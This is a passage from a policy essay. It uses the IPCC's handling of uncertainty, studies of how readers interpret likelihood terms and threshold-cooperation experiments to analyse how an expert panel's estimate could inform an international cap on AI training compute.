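| Fifth Assessment, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C (likely) | None |
| Sixth Assessment, 2021 | 2.5–4°C (likely), 2–5°C (very likely) | 3°C |

In 2007 the IPCC judged the evidence good enough to raise the lower end of its range for climate sensitivity, but in 2013 it returned to the earlier figure. New estimates from the temperature record pointed to about 2°C, while climate models averaged a little over 3°C. The IPCC gave no best estimate in 2013 because these lines of evidence disagreed.

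The Sixth Assessment narrowed the range for climate sensitivity mainly by combining the evidence differently. It looked for values that fitted the physics of clouds, the temperature record and ancient climates all at once, rather than relying on the spread of model results. Researchers had also found that an unusual pattern of ocean warming had made estimates from the temperature record too low. Even then, the report gave high confidence to the lower end of its "very likely" range but only medium confidence to the upper end.

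The 2007 range concealed a disagreement about its upper tail. Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, describes trying to explain that range to American policymakers. If 66 per cent of the probability lies between 2 and 4.5°C, and the rest splits evenly above and below, there is a 17 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C, about the same as the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. The IPCC had not given that probability. It had written instead that higher values "cannot be excluded", which Socolow thought sounded like a stock prospectus.

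Socolow obtained an unpublished chart that Martin Manning, a leader of the working group, had drawn up for its deliberations. On it, the region above 4.5°C still carried both labels, "17%" and "Cannot be excluded". Manning explained that some authors considered such values "very unlikely", while others thought nobody could assign them a probability. Socolow infers that the first group would have put the chance at about 5 per cent. The authors had less trouble calling values under 1.5°C "very unlikely", so of the two extremes, readers got a probability only for the milder one.

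The published studies were just as divided. Of the eleven that Socolow looked at, four put the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at 22 to 28 per cent, five at 3 to 9 per cent, one at 14 per cent and one at 48 per cent.

Later evidence didn't support the more alarming studies. If the probability outside the 2021 ranges is split evenly above and below them, there is a 17 per cent chance of more than 4°C and a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C would then be roughly 10 per cent, between the figures the authors disagreed over in 2007. Although the wording hid that disagreement, the range doesn't seem to have understated the danger.

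### The ice left out of the sea-level figures

The critics have a stronger case on sea level. The Third Assessment had judged it very unlikely that rapid changes in ice-sheet flow would speed up sea-level rise this century. The next report (IPCC, 2007) acknowledged that new observations in Antarctica and Greenland had reopened the question. Much of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula had broken up within weeks in early 2002, and the glaciers behind it had started flowing faster into the sea. Models at the time could not reproduce either event.

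*Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes four choices open to the scientists who wrote the Fourth Assessment. They could use the ice-flow models with a warning, give several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was, present the part they could calculate as a probable lower bound, or leave future changes in ice flow out of the numbers. They chose the last option, adding only a small term that kept the flow at its recent rate. The published range for sea level rise was 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century.

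The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* attributes the omission to the lack of a basis in published literature. It also warns that ice flow could increase. If the flow grew in step with temperature, the upper figures would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres, and the summary adds that larger values cannot be excluded.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another consensus. In passages reprinted by the magazine Grist, they point out that the upper limit for projected sea-level rise had come down since 2001, just as observations were showing that the models lacked an important process. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. They also note that most researchers had discounted the chemical reactions behind the Antarctic ozone hole, and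 nearly all models had left them out, until observers reported the hole in 1985.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who had helped to lead or write the assessment, called these criticisms misleading in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), and pointed to the warnings in the summary. A footnote in the summary also suggests that the upper limit fell mostly because the method changed, since the Third Assessment would have had similar ranges if it had treated uncertainty in the same way. Oppenheimer and colleagues replied in their *Response* (2008) that numbers catch readers' attention, "whereas qualifications are often ignored", and that people were already quoting 59 centimetres without any qualification.

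Both sides were partly right, since the IPCC had disclosed the omission but people could quote the number without the disclosure. This matters even more for a cap, because a treaty contains the number without the caveat.

The IPCC later changed its practice. Its 2021 report gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100, from 28 centimetres to about a metre across emission scenarios. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres was possible under very high emissions because scientists understand the ice sheets so poorly. The IPCC didn't claim to know the probability of such a rise, but coastal planners at least had a figure for the bad case.

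### Whether the error always runs the same way

Brysse and colleagues think the sea-level case is part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unremarkable one. They also know that the public punishes false alarms more than failures to warn. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. NASA then resolved not to issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

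Some figures support the pattern of under-prediction. The Third Assessment projected a sea-level rise of under 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any of the models used for the Fourth Assessment, and no projection up to then had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Brysse and colleagues also interviewed ozone and climate scientists. One of them, Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses had often been more pessimistic than those in recent IPCC reports. Brysse and colleagues regard declining to give any estimate as the extreme form of under-prediction.

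There is also evidence against the charge, some of it in their own paper. The First Assessment predicted more warming than followed, and its median projection of sea level rise was also too high. The IPCC's statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of a later group of ten specialists with a wide range of views. The Fourth Assessment exaggerated when it said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim the IPCC withdrew in 2010. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard University responds to a similar charge by saying that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

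Most of these comparisons also test a projection's central estimate, rather than the probability it gives to extreme outcomes. If the sea rises faster than the central estimate, that estimate was probably too low, but one observed outcome can't show whether an extreme rise given a 5 per cent chance should have been given 10 per cent. The comparisons are few, and their data overlap.

The record supports a narrower claim: scientists writing by consensus tend to leave out what they can't model, which makes the number they publish look more certain than it is. Whether this understates the danger depends on what they leave out. The ice-flow processes missing from sea-level projections mostly threatened to raise the sea further. Omissions from an estimate of where dangerous AI capabilities begin would also understate the danger, because including a missed method could only lower the figure.

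The cultural part of the argument is harder to apply to AI. Like NASA, an AI panel would face accusations of spreading alarm, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worried people are more likely to take up AI forecasting. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

### How a group loses its tail

The IPCC's warning about groups that grow overconfident as they converge predates the 2010 guidance note. John A (2007) quoted it on the blog Climate Audit from the guidance for the Fourth Assessment, so the authors who settled on "cannot be excluded" already had that warning.

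Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that unless members of a group first write down their judgements privately, the group may not discuss important views properly and its ranges may be too narrow. But they call this step only "one possible way" to avoid the problem, and their note does not require anyone to publish what the members wrote.

A hypothetical panel shows why this matters for a cap. Thirty members put the median onset of a dangerous capability at 10^27 FLOP and ten put it at 10^25, and each member's probability curve has a standard deviation of 1 in the exponent. The members might negotiate a single curve centred on the average of their exponents, 26.5, with the same standard deviation, or they might keep their own curves and average the probabilities.

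| Cap | The thirty | The ten | Negotiated curve | Average of the forty probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.1% | 16% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2% | 50% | 7% | 14% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16% | 84% | 31% | 33% |

The two methods nearly agree at 10^26 FLOP, but at 10^24 the negotiated curve gives a probability almost seven times lower. This gap arises even though nobody on the panel has suppressed anything or acted in bad faith. Compromising removed the disagreement between members that made the tail thick. Private judgements would preserve that disagreement, provided the panel used them in the final estimate and not just to start the conversation.

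They wouldn't correct the members' own overconfidence. Socolow notes that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty in their own estimates, and that a group of them often fails to widen its range even after seeing how much its members disagree. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that experts particularly underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding how a system works. If all forty members had drawn their curves too narrowly, the average would also be too low in the tail.

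### What readers take from "very unlikely"

A panel could correctly estimate the probability of an unlikely but grave outcome and still mislead people with its wording. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, who read sentences from the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report in 17 languages and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. In most countries, participants who saw the numerical range printed next to the term came closer to the intended meaning than those who could consult the IPCC's conversion table.

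Even IPCC authors interpret the panel's likelihood terms differently. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on the Sixth Assessment about the probability ranges they attached to "likely" and "very unlikely". Their answers only partly matched the official ranges. The experts gave wider ranges when the term came with "medium confidence", and wider still when it appeared in a real IPCC sentence, such as one about the collapse of an Atlantic current.

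Negative words such as "unlikely" cause a different problem. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. One compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" among 481 UK residents.

| | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
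| Completed the forecast with a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

"Unlikely" and "a small probability" conveyed similar probabilities, but "unlikely" turned readers' attention to the event not happening. It also made many of them think of outcomes beyond anything in the evidence. When 414 people read the phrases in newspaper headlines, they thought fewer scientists would agree with the "unlikely" forecast. The effect was large for warming in Australia but small for rainfall in Africa. In a further experiment with 802 people, a numerical range of 10 to 33 per cent worked about as well as "a small probability". The wording made no difference to how concerned these readers felt, so a panel shouldn't expect better phrasing to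 prompt action by alarming readers. However, Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was given "a small probability".

Suppose, then, that a minister reads that danger-onset compute is "very unlikely" to be below 10^24.6 FLOP. In the invented estimate for the pathogen capability, with its median of 10^26.5, the probability of an onset below that point is exactly 10 per cent. The minister may guess a figure higher than 10 per cent, as Budescu's readers did. Yet the words also invite the minister to think of reasons why danger won't begin so low, to suspect that the experts are divided, and to picture values below 10^24.6 as lying outside the evidence altogether. It would be natural to conclude that 10^24.6 is a safe floor and to propose it as the cap. (Mastrandrea and colleagues add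 that readers may also adjust what a term means to them according to how bad the outcome would be.)

A better sentence would be "There is a one in ten chance that 4 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to build this model." The quantity is the same, and it is about the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Few ministers would find that sentence reassuring. These experiments tested members of the public and climate authors rather than ministers with advisers, but advisers presumably read "unlikely" much as other people do.

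### How far AI experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues describe experts' disagreement about loss of control. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others don't, because they expect AI systems never to develop the necessary capabilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also disagree about which combination of capabilities would be enough for loss of control to occur. Bengio and colleagues conclude that its likelihood is uncertain, that its severity could be extreme, and that it is still difficult to say at what thresholds models would warrant mandatory safeguards.

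Reporting a disagreement without numbers is more candid than forcing a consensus, but a negotiator can't do much with it. Two camps that put the probability at 1 and 3 per cent would look the same as two that put it at 0.01 and 50 per cent. For setting a cap, such a report is little better than one that says a grave outcome "cannot be excluded".

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that repeatedly asks the same experts for forecasts. Across all its questions, about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If estimates of danger-onset compute varied in the same way, a panel that published the curve of its typical member would leave out half the variance. The standard deviation in the invented estimate would shrink from 1.5 to about 1.06, and the estimated chance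 that 10^24 FLOP is enough would fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

On one of the project's questions, the median forecast alone would not have shown how far apart the experts were. The question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 the median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 per cent or less and another quarter at 81 per cent or more. For 2030, a quarter put it at 10 per cent or less and another quarter at 50 per cent or more.

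Forecasts also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the previous forecast. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it to write software. The group's next update, in the middle of the year, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

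AI Futures Project is a small group whose members expect faster progress than most experts do. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. But the project's model is still relevant because it produces something close to an onset estimate for a different capability. It uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) that an automated coder requires. This shows that forecasters can at least write down such an estimate and revise it in public.

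The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a useful check on changes in a panel's estimates. In 2026 the institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 from the first round of its expert panel, held in the summer of 2025. A scientific panel that repeated its question about where dangerous capabilities begin could tell whether its estimate had changed because members changed their minds or because the membership was different.

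### Which form of report would mislead least

A single range is easiest to use and does little harm when experts broadly agree, but when they don't, it either averages out the disagreement or hides it with wording. *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on how the IPCC works, cites political philosophers who object to this for a different reason from Oppenheimer's. They think a report that masks legitimate dissent damages science itself.

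Several named ranges would be better if each were named for the assumption behind it. A panel could give one estimate for published methods and another for private methods that are three times as efficient. In the invented estimate for pathogens, assuming the private methods would raise the chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough from 5 to 9 per cent. Readers would see what had been hard to model and how much it mattered. The IPCC did something similar in 2021 when it gave a separate figure for poorly understood ice-sheet processes. The panel would also need to say how probable it thinks the second assumption is. Otherwise, each government could pick the range it prefers.

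Socolow wanted IPCC authors to report their disagreement in numbers, stating that some of them put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 17 per cent and others at 5 per cent, and to explain why they differed. The explanation would be as useful as the figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows how a survey can trace a disagreement to its source by measuring how much of the spread comes from each underlying belief. Experts estimating where dangerous capabilities begin might differ over how much help a novice needs, what private developers can already do, or how far a test result applies to a real laboratory. Researchers can settle the first question by running trials, but the second requires disclosure from companies.

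For a cap, the least misleading report would probably attach the division of opinion to the probability for each limit that negotiators are considering. The invented panel of forty might write:

> There is about a 4 per cent chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough to build this model. Thirty of us put the chance near 0.1 per cent and ten near 16 per cent, mainly because we disagree about how much compute unpublished methods could save.

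The 4 per cent figure depends on the convention of counting every member equally. If the panel had twenty members in each camp, the figure would be 8 per cent on the same evidence. Printing each camp's figure lets a government that distrusts the average see how much weight it would have to give either camp before its choice of cap changed.

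## Why states given the same estimate would want different caps

Two governments could accept every figure in a panel's estimate and still propose very different caps. The panel can estimate how likely it is that 10^24 FLOP is enough to build a dangerous model, but its scientists can't decide for a government whether that risk is worth taking, because that depends on what the country stands to gain and lose.

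### From a tolerance to a cap

A state's risk tolerance, p, is the probability of allowing a dangerous model that it will accept when it agrees to a cap. Since F(c) is the probability that c FLOP is enough for such a model, the highest cap the state can accept is the amount of compute at which F(c) equals p. Statisticians call this the p-quantile of the estimate. When the estimate is a bell curve over the exponent, the formula is short:

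log10(cap) = median + z(p) × standard deviation

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For 5 per cent it is −1.645. The invented estimate for the pathogen capability has a median exponent of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a state that tolerates a 5 per cent risk gets a cap exponent of 26.5 − 1.645 × 1.5, or about 24.0.

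| Risk tolerance | z(p) | Highest acceptable cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.33 | 10^23.0 FLOP |
| 5% | −1.645 | 10^24.0 FLOP |
| 10% | −1.28 | 10^24.6 FLOP |
| 33% | −0.44 | 10^25.8 FLOP |

The states at 1 and 10 per cent want caps that differ 37-fold, although they agree on the science. The cap at 1 per cent would have ruled out GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The cap at 33 per cent would still allow Llama 3.1 405B.

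A tolerance of 1 per cent is lax by the standards of some other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage at a reactor. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, the formula gives a cap of 10^20.9 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the cap at 1 per cent. That figure is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve almost four standard deviations from its centre, where a panel would know next to nothing. A government that wanted nuclear standards of safety therefore could not use an onset estimate to set a cap that met them.

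Better science would bring the caps closer together even if no state's tolerance changed. The gap between two states' caps, in powers of ten, is the difference between their z values multiplied by the standard deviation. If research cut the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.5, the caps of states with tolerances of 1 and 10 per cent would differ by a factor of a little over 3 instead of 37.

Differences in belief and in risk tolerance can also offset each other. A government that tolerates a 10 per cent risk and accepts the median of 10^26.5 would set a cap of 10^24.6, and so would one that tolerates only 1 per cent but puts the median at 10^28.1. Both could sign the same treaty. But if new evidence persuaded both that the median was 10^26.5, the more cautious government would want to cut the cap to 10^23.0, while the other would see no reason to change it.

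Two states that agree to compromise could still disagree about how to average their positions. If one tolerates a risk of 1 per cent and the other 33 per cent, averaging the exponents of their caps gives a cap of 10^24.4, which carries a risk of about 8 per cent. Averaging their tolerances gives 17 per cent and a cap of about 10^25.1, more than four times higher. Neither method is more scientific, so each delegation would presumably prefer the one that gave a cap closer to its own.

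### What makes a state more or less tolerant

A government can decide how much risk to tolerate by comparing what it would gain from more compute with what it might lose. Suppose each tenfold increase in permitted compute is worth one unit to a state, and that it would lose ten units on average if it allowed a dangerous model. The state should raise the cap until a further small increase adds as much expected loss as benefit. On the invented estimate, that happens at 10^24.4 FLOP, where the risk is 8 per cent. A state that expected to lose fifty units would stop at 10^23.1 FLOP, where the risk is about 1 per cent, so a loss five times larger makes the cap twenty times lower. A state that expected to lose less than about 3.8 units would benefit from every increase and want no cap.

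How much a state expects to benefit from a higher cap depends heavily on how close it is to the frontier. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would force companies that already train above that level to give up their most profitable line of work, and most of the world's largest AI clusters are in the United States. A country with no such companies would lose only the better models it might have bought. It might even narrow the gap, because many countries could afford to train models at that limit. So a leading state has reason to prefer a higher cap than a lagging state would, even if both are equally afraid of the danger.

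A state that fears a rival will prefer a higher cap. Suppose the state that expects to lose ten units thinks there is an even chance that a rival will build the dangerous model whatever the treaty permits. Its own restraint can then prevent only half of the expected loss, so it should count five units instead of ten. Its preferred cap rises from 10^24.4 to 10^25.4 FLOP, and its tolerance from 8 to about 23 per cent, even though it is as worried about the danger as before.

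Doubts about verification can instead lower the cap a state wants. If a state tolerates a total risk of 10 per cent and sees a 5 per cent chance that someone will build a dangerous model in secret, it has only about 5 per cent left for the runs the treaty allows. Its cap falls from 10^24.6 to 10^24.1. If it puts the chance of successful cheating above 10 per cent, no cap is low enough, and it will either insist on stricter inspections or stay out of the treaty.

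States also differ in their exposure to harm. An engineered pandemic would cross borders and would probably do the most damage in countries with the weakest hospitals. Those countries have the least influence over training runs elsewhere. On the invented estimate, a state that would accept at most a 1 per cent risk would face a 33 per cent risk if the leading powers set the cap at 10^25.8 FLOP, and staying out of the treaty would not lower that risk.

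### Where governments stand

The United States has objected both to a UN role and to international limits. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

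President Trump went further at the General Assembly in September, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His reasons included that AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution and that whoever masters it first wins (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). In the terms of the invented example, he expects a large benefit and fears a rival, and both are reasons to want a high cap or none. But Trump also compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming, whom he considers discredited, which is a disagreement about the facts rather than about how much risk to accept.

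American domestic policy has been similar. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that in May the White House dropped a draft order for 90-day federal safety tests after companies objected. In late September, six rival labs signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House that does not require outside audits. Trump's speech did not specifically mention a compute cap, but his objection seems to rule one out.

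China voted for the panel. Its two main statements, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, support a role for the UN and propose no limit on training compute. The 2023 text also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. A cap that applied equally to everyone might satisfy that principle, but one that let American companies keep their existing larger models could easily look like obstruction.

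*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, gives a hint of how Chinese experts think. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, which drew on many Chinese contributors, including people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as people from foreign institutions. They define frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for training compute. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. This is closer to measuring danger directly than to capping compute. However, Qiao and colleagues say they speak for no country, so their report is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept.

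Britain has made the most concrete diplomatic offer. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement contains no compute cap or figure from which to derive one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may be more specific.

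The British government also knows how little it can predict. On 30 November, Burnham read a parliamentary committee a letter from the institute, which warned that it is "highly uncertain" how far AI will speed up its own development (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Ministers want an international agreement before they introduce legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes the outcome of the negotiation more important, and Krasodomski (2026) observes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it needs the support of both the United States and China.

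The European Union has gone further in law than any of these governments, but the 10^25 threshold in its AI Act only triggers duties, so a negotiator can infer little from it about the cap the EU would want.

Many states without frontier developers want firmer rules. Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures just before the General Assembly, but neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation from the same podium as Trump, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

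These states also have reasons to be wary of a cap. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken part in no influential international process on AI governance. Many of them lack the computing power, data and specialists to assess models themselves, so they couldn't easily check an onset estimate. They also hope AI will improve their schools, clinics and farms. A cap might protect them from a danger created elsewhere, or it might make permanent the lead of countries that trained large models before it took effect.

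None of these statements from Washington, Beijing, London, Brasília or the UN includes a position on a specific compute cap or on how high a probability of disaster a government would accept. Negotiators would have to obtain both during the talks.

### Whether cooperation needs a known threshold

If governments want such different caps and can't be sure where danger begins, they might not cooperate at all. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment on a similar problem, in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game where a group could pay to avoid a shared disaster.

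They divided the students into 40 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group's common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned every player 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost a further sum, usually €15. (A separate fund of €20, which they couldn't spend on chips, ensured that nobody lost their own money.) Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

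Ten groups played under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Threshold | Loss per player | Average pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 chips | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the disaster |
| Loss uncertain | 150 chips | €10–20 | 156 | All 10 avoided it |
| Threshold uncertain | 100–200 chips | €15 | 77 | Disaster certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for the other |
| Both uncertain | 100–200 chips | €10–20 | 80 | Disaster certain for 7 groups, 80–91% likely for the others |

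A spinning wheel settled the uncertain values after everyone had paid. All four groups that still had some chance of escape lost.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. It also made the players less honest about their intentions. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips or more, but most contributed less than they had pledged. Many proposed less than the safe level of 200 because they thought others would find it more credible.

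Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the nine other players have each bought 15. The tenth player can reach it by buying the last 15 chips for €6. Not buying them would save that €6 but cost the player €15 from the disaster and 75 cents in lost earnings from the chips, so the player is better off contributing. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes this as nature herself enforcing the agreement.

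Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the nine others have each bought the maximum of 20 chips. The tenth player's ten expensive chips would cost €10. They would raise the chance of safety from 90 to 100 per cent, which is worth €1.50 to that player, and earn the player another 50 cents. A selfish player therefore keeps the €10. Everyone else can make the same calculation, so contributions collapse, even though each player would be €14 better off if all bought 20 chips than if nobody bought any.

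Most players described themselves as risk-averse, but this had no detectable effect on what they did. That complicates a treaty, because a state's risk tolerance may determine the cap it asks for, while incentives may matter more to whether it complies.

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

A second experiment tested how much uncertainty players could bear. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated a dividing line for the width of the range in which the threshold might lie:

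maximum width = loss from disaster / (cost of an expensive chip − its benefit to the buyer)

In the game, this is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. Within a range W chips wide, withholding one expensive chip saves 95 cents but raises the risk of disaster by 1/W, at an expected cost of €15/W. Withholding therefore loses money if W is below 15.8 and the others do their part, but saves money on balance if W is larger.

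They again used groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five ranges.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Width | Groups that avoided the disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

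The results at 150 and 100–200 match those of the earlier experiment exactly, so these were apparently the same groups, and the two papers together rest on about 70 groups of students. Still, the pattern fits the theory well. Cooperation broke down as the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20 chips, and the predicted breakdown point lies between those widths. The average threshold stayed the same throughout. Slightly better knowledge of the threshold would have greatly helped a group at 140–160 but would not have helped one at 135–165.

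*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* discusses signs of an approaching threshold as a possible remedy. For AI, the equivalent would be tests on successive generations of models. Barrett and Dannenberg are cautious about such warnings, which can fail, give false alarms or come too late to be of much use.

An agreed onset estimate could help even if its range stayed wide. In related experiments, cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the cost fairly. Governments without an agreed estimate know neither the threshold nor the odds. A panel could at least give them common odds, though players with common odds still failed when the threshold range was 100–200.

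### From poker chips to training runs

Whether a state would comply with a treaty on AI depends on how much it stands to lose as well as on how uncertain the threshold is. The uncertainty alone would make a treaty seem hopeless, because the players could hardly cope with a threshold that was uncertain by 7 per cent either way, and the very likely range in the invented onset estimate runs from 10^24 to 10^29 FLOP. In the earlier example, each tenfold increase in compute was worth one unit to a state. If, for simplicity, every exponent between 24 and 29 is equally likely, a state has reason to stay at 10^24 while the others do, provided it expects to lose more than five units from a dangerous model. A state that expected to lose ten units would therefore comply, but one that expected to lose three would not. If the range of exponents were half as wide, the second state would comply too.

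The loss a government expects from crossing the threshold could matter as much as the precision of the estimate. A government that dismisses the warnings will put that loss near zero, and no plausible amount of research on where the threshold lies would persuade it to accept a cap below it. Evidence that the danger is real would do more to change its position.

AI also differs from the game because the danger depends on the largest training run anyone carries out, not on the total of all runs. In the game, chips add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. But if one state trains at 10^26 FLOP, the others gain no safety by staying at 10^24, and each has a reason to catch up. A single violation can therefore undo the agreement even if the resulting model is harmless.

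It helps that few countries could currently train a model near the frontier, because a treaty with fewer parties is less likely to be broken. Of the 200 players who knew the threshold in the 2012 experiment, two gave far less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. If every party to a treaty had the same 1 per cent chance of breaking it, the chance of at least one violation would be about 2 per cent with two parties, 10 per cent with ten and 39 per cent with fifty. The players were students, so only the pattern should be applied to states, not the exact figures. As methods improve and chips spread, more countries will be able to train such models, and an agreement between the United States and China would provide less protection.

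Unlike states, the students were also equals. Hurlstone, a psychologist who has reviewed research on climate cooperation, lists unequal responsibility, wealth and exposure to risk among the factors that affect such cooperation. The countries that would give up most under an AI treaty are also the ones whose violations would matter most, and they may not be the most exposed to harm.

The biggest difference between a treaty and Barrett and Dannenberg's game favours the treaty, because the players moved once, in secret, and could punish nobody. States can inspect each other, and a large training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors might catch a violation before the model exists. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty where fear of the threshold isn't enough. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining made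 sense for each country once the lost trade outweighed the gain from free riding. An AI treaty could similarly cut off the supply of advanced chips to countries that stay out.

A state that would lose its chip supply by training above a known cap of 10^24 FLOP has reason to comply whether danger begins at 10^25 or 10^28 FLOP. Governments would still need an estimate of where danger begins to choose the cap and to persuade themselves that the penalty was worth imposing. The estimate would not need to be precise, as long as the countries that control the chips were willing to enforce the agreement against each other.

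## How governments have contested scientific estimates in past negotiations

Governments that want different caps have reason to influence the estimate behind them, and they have tried to do this in other negotiations for decades. The IPCC's member governments argue over the wording of its summaries. Fishing nations have set a quota far above a scientific estimate without trying to change the estimate. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking a nuclear treaty largely because of a disputed conversion factor. Governments caused much less trouble for the scientists who advised them on the ozone layer, and the scientists' procedures only partly explain why.

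### How line-by-line approval works

Governments edit an IPCC report's summary for policymakers but not the full report, which can run to more than a thousand pages. The summary is about thirty pages long, and ministers and journalists are much more likely to read it. Experts and governments review the drafts, and then governments approve the summary line by line in a plenary session, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

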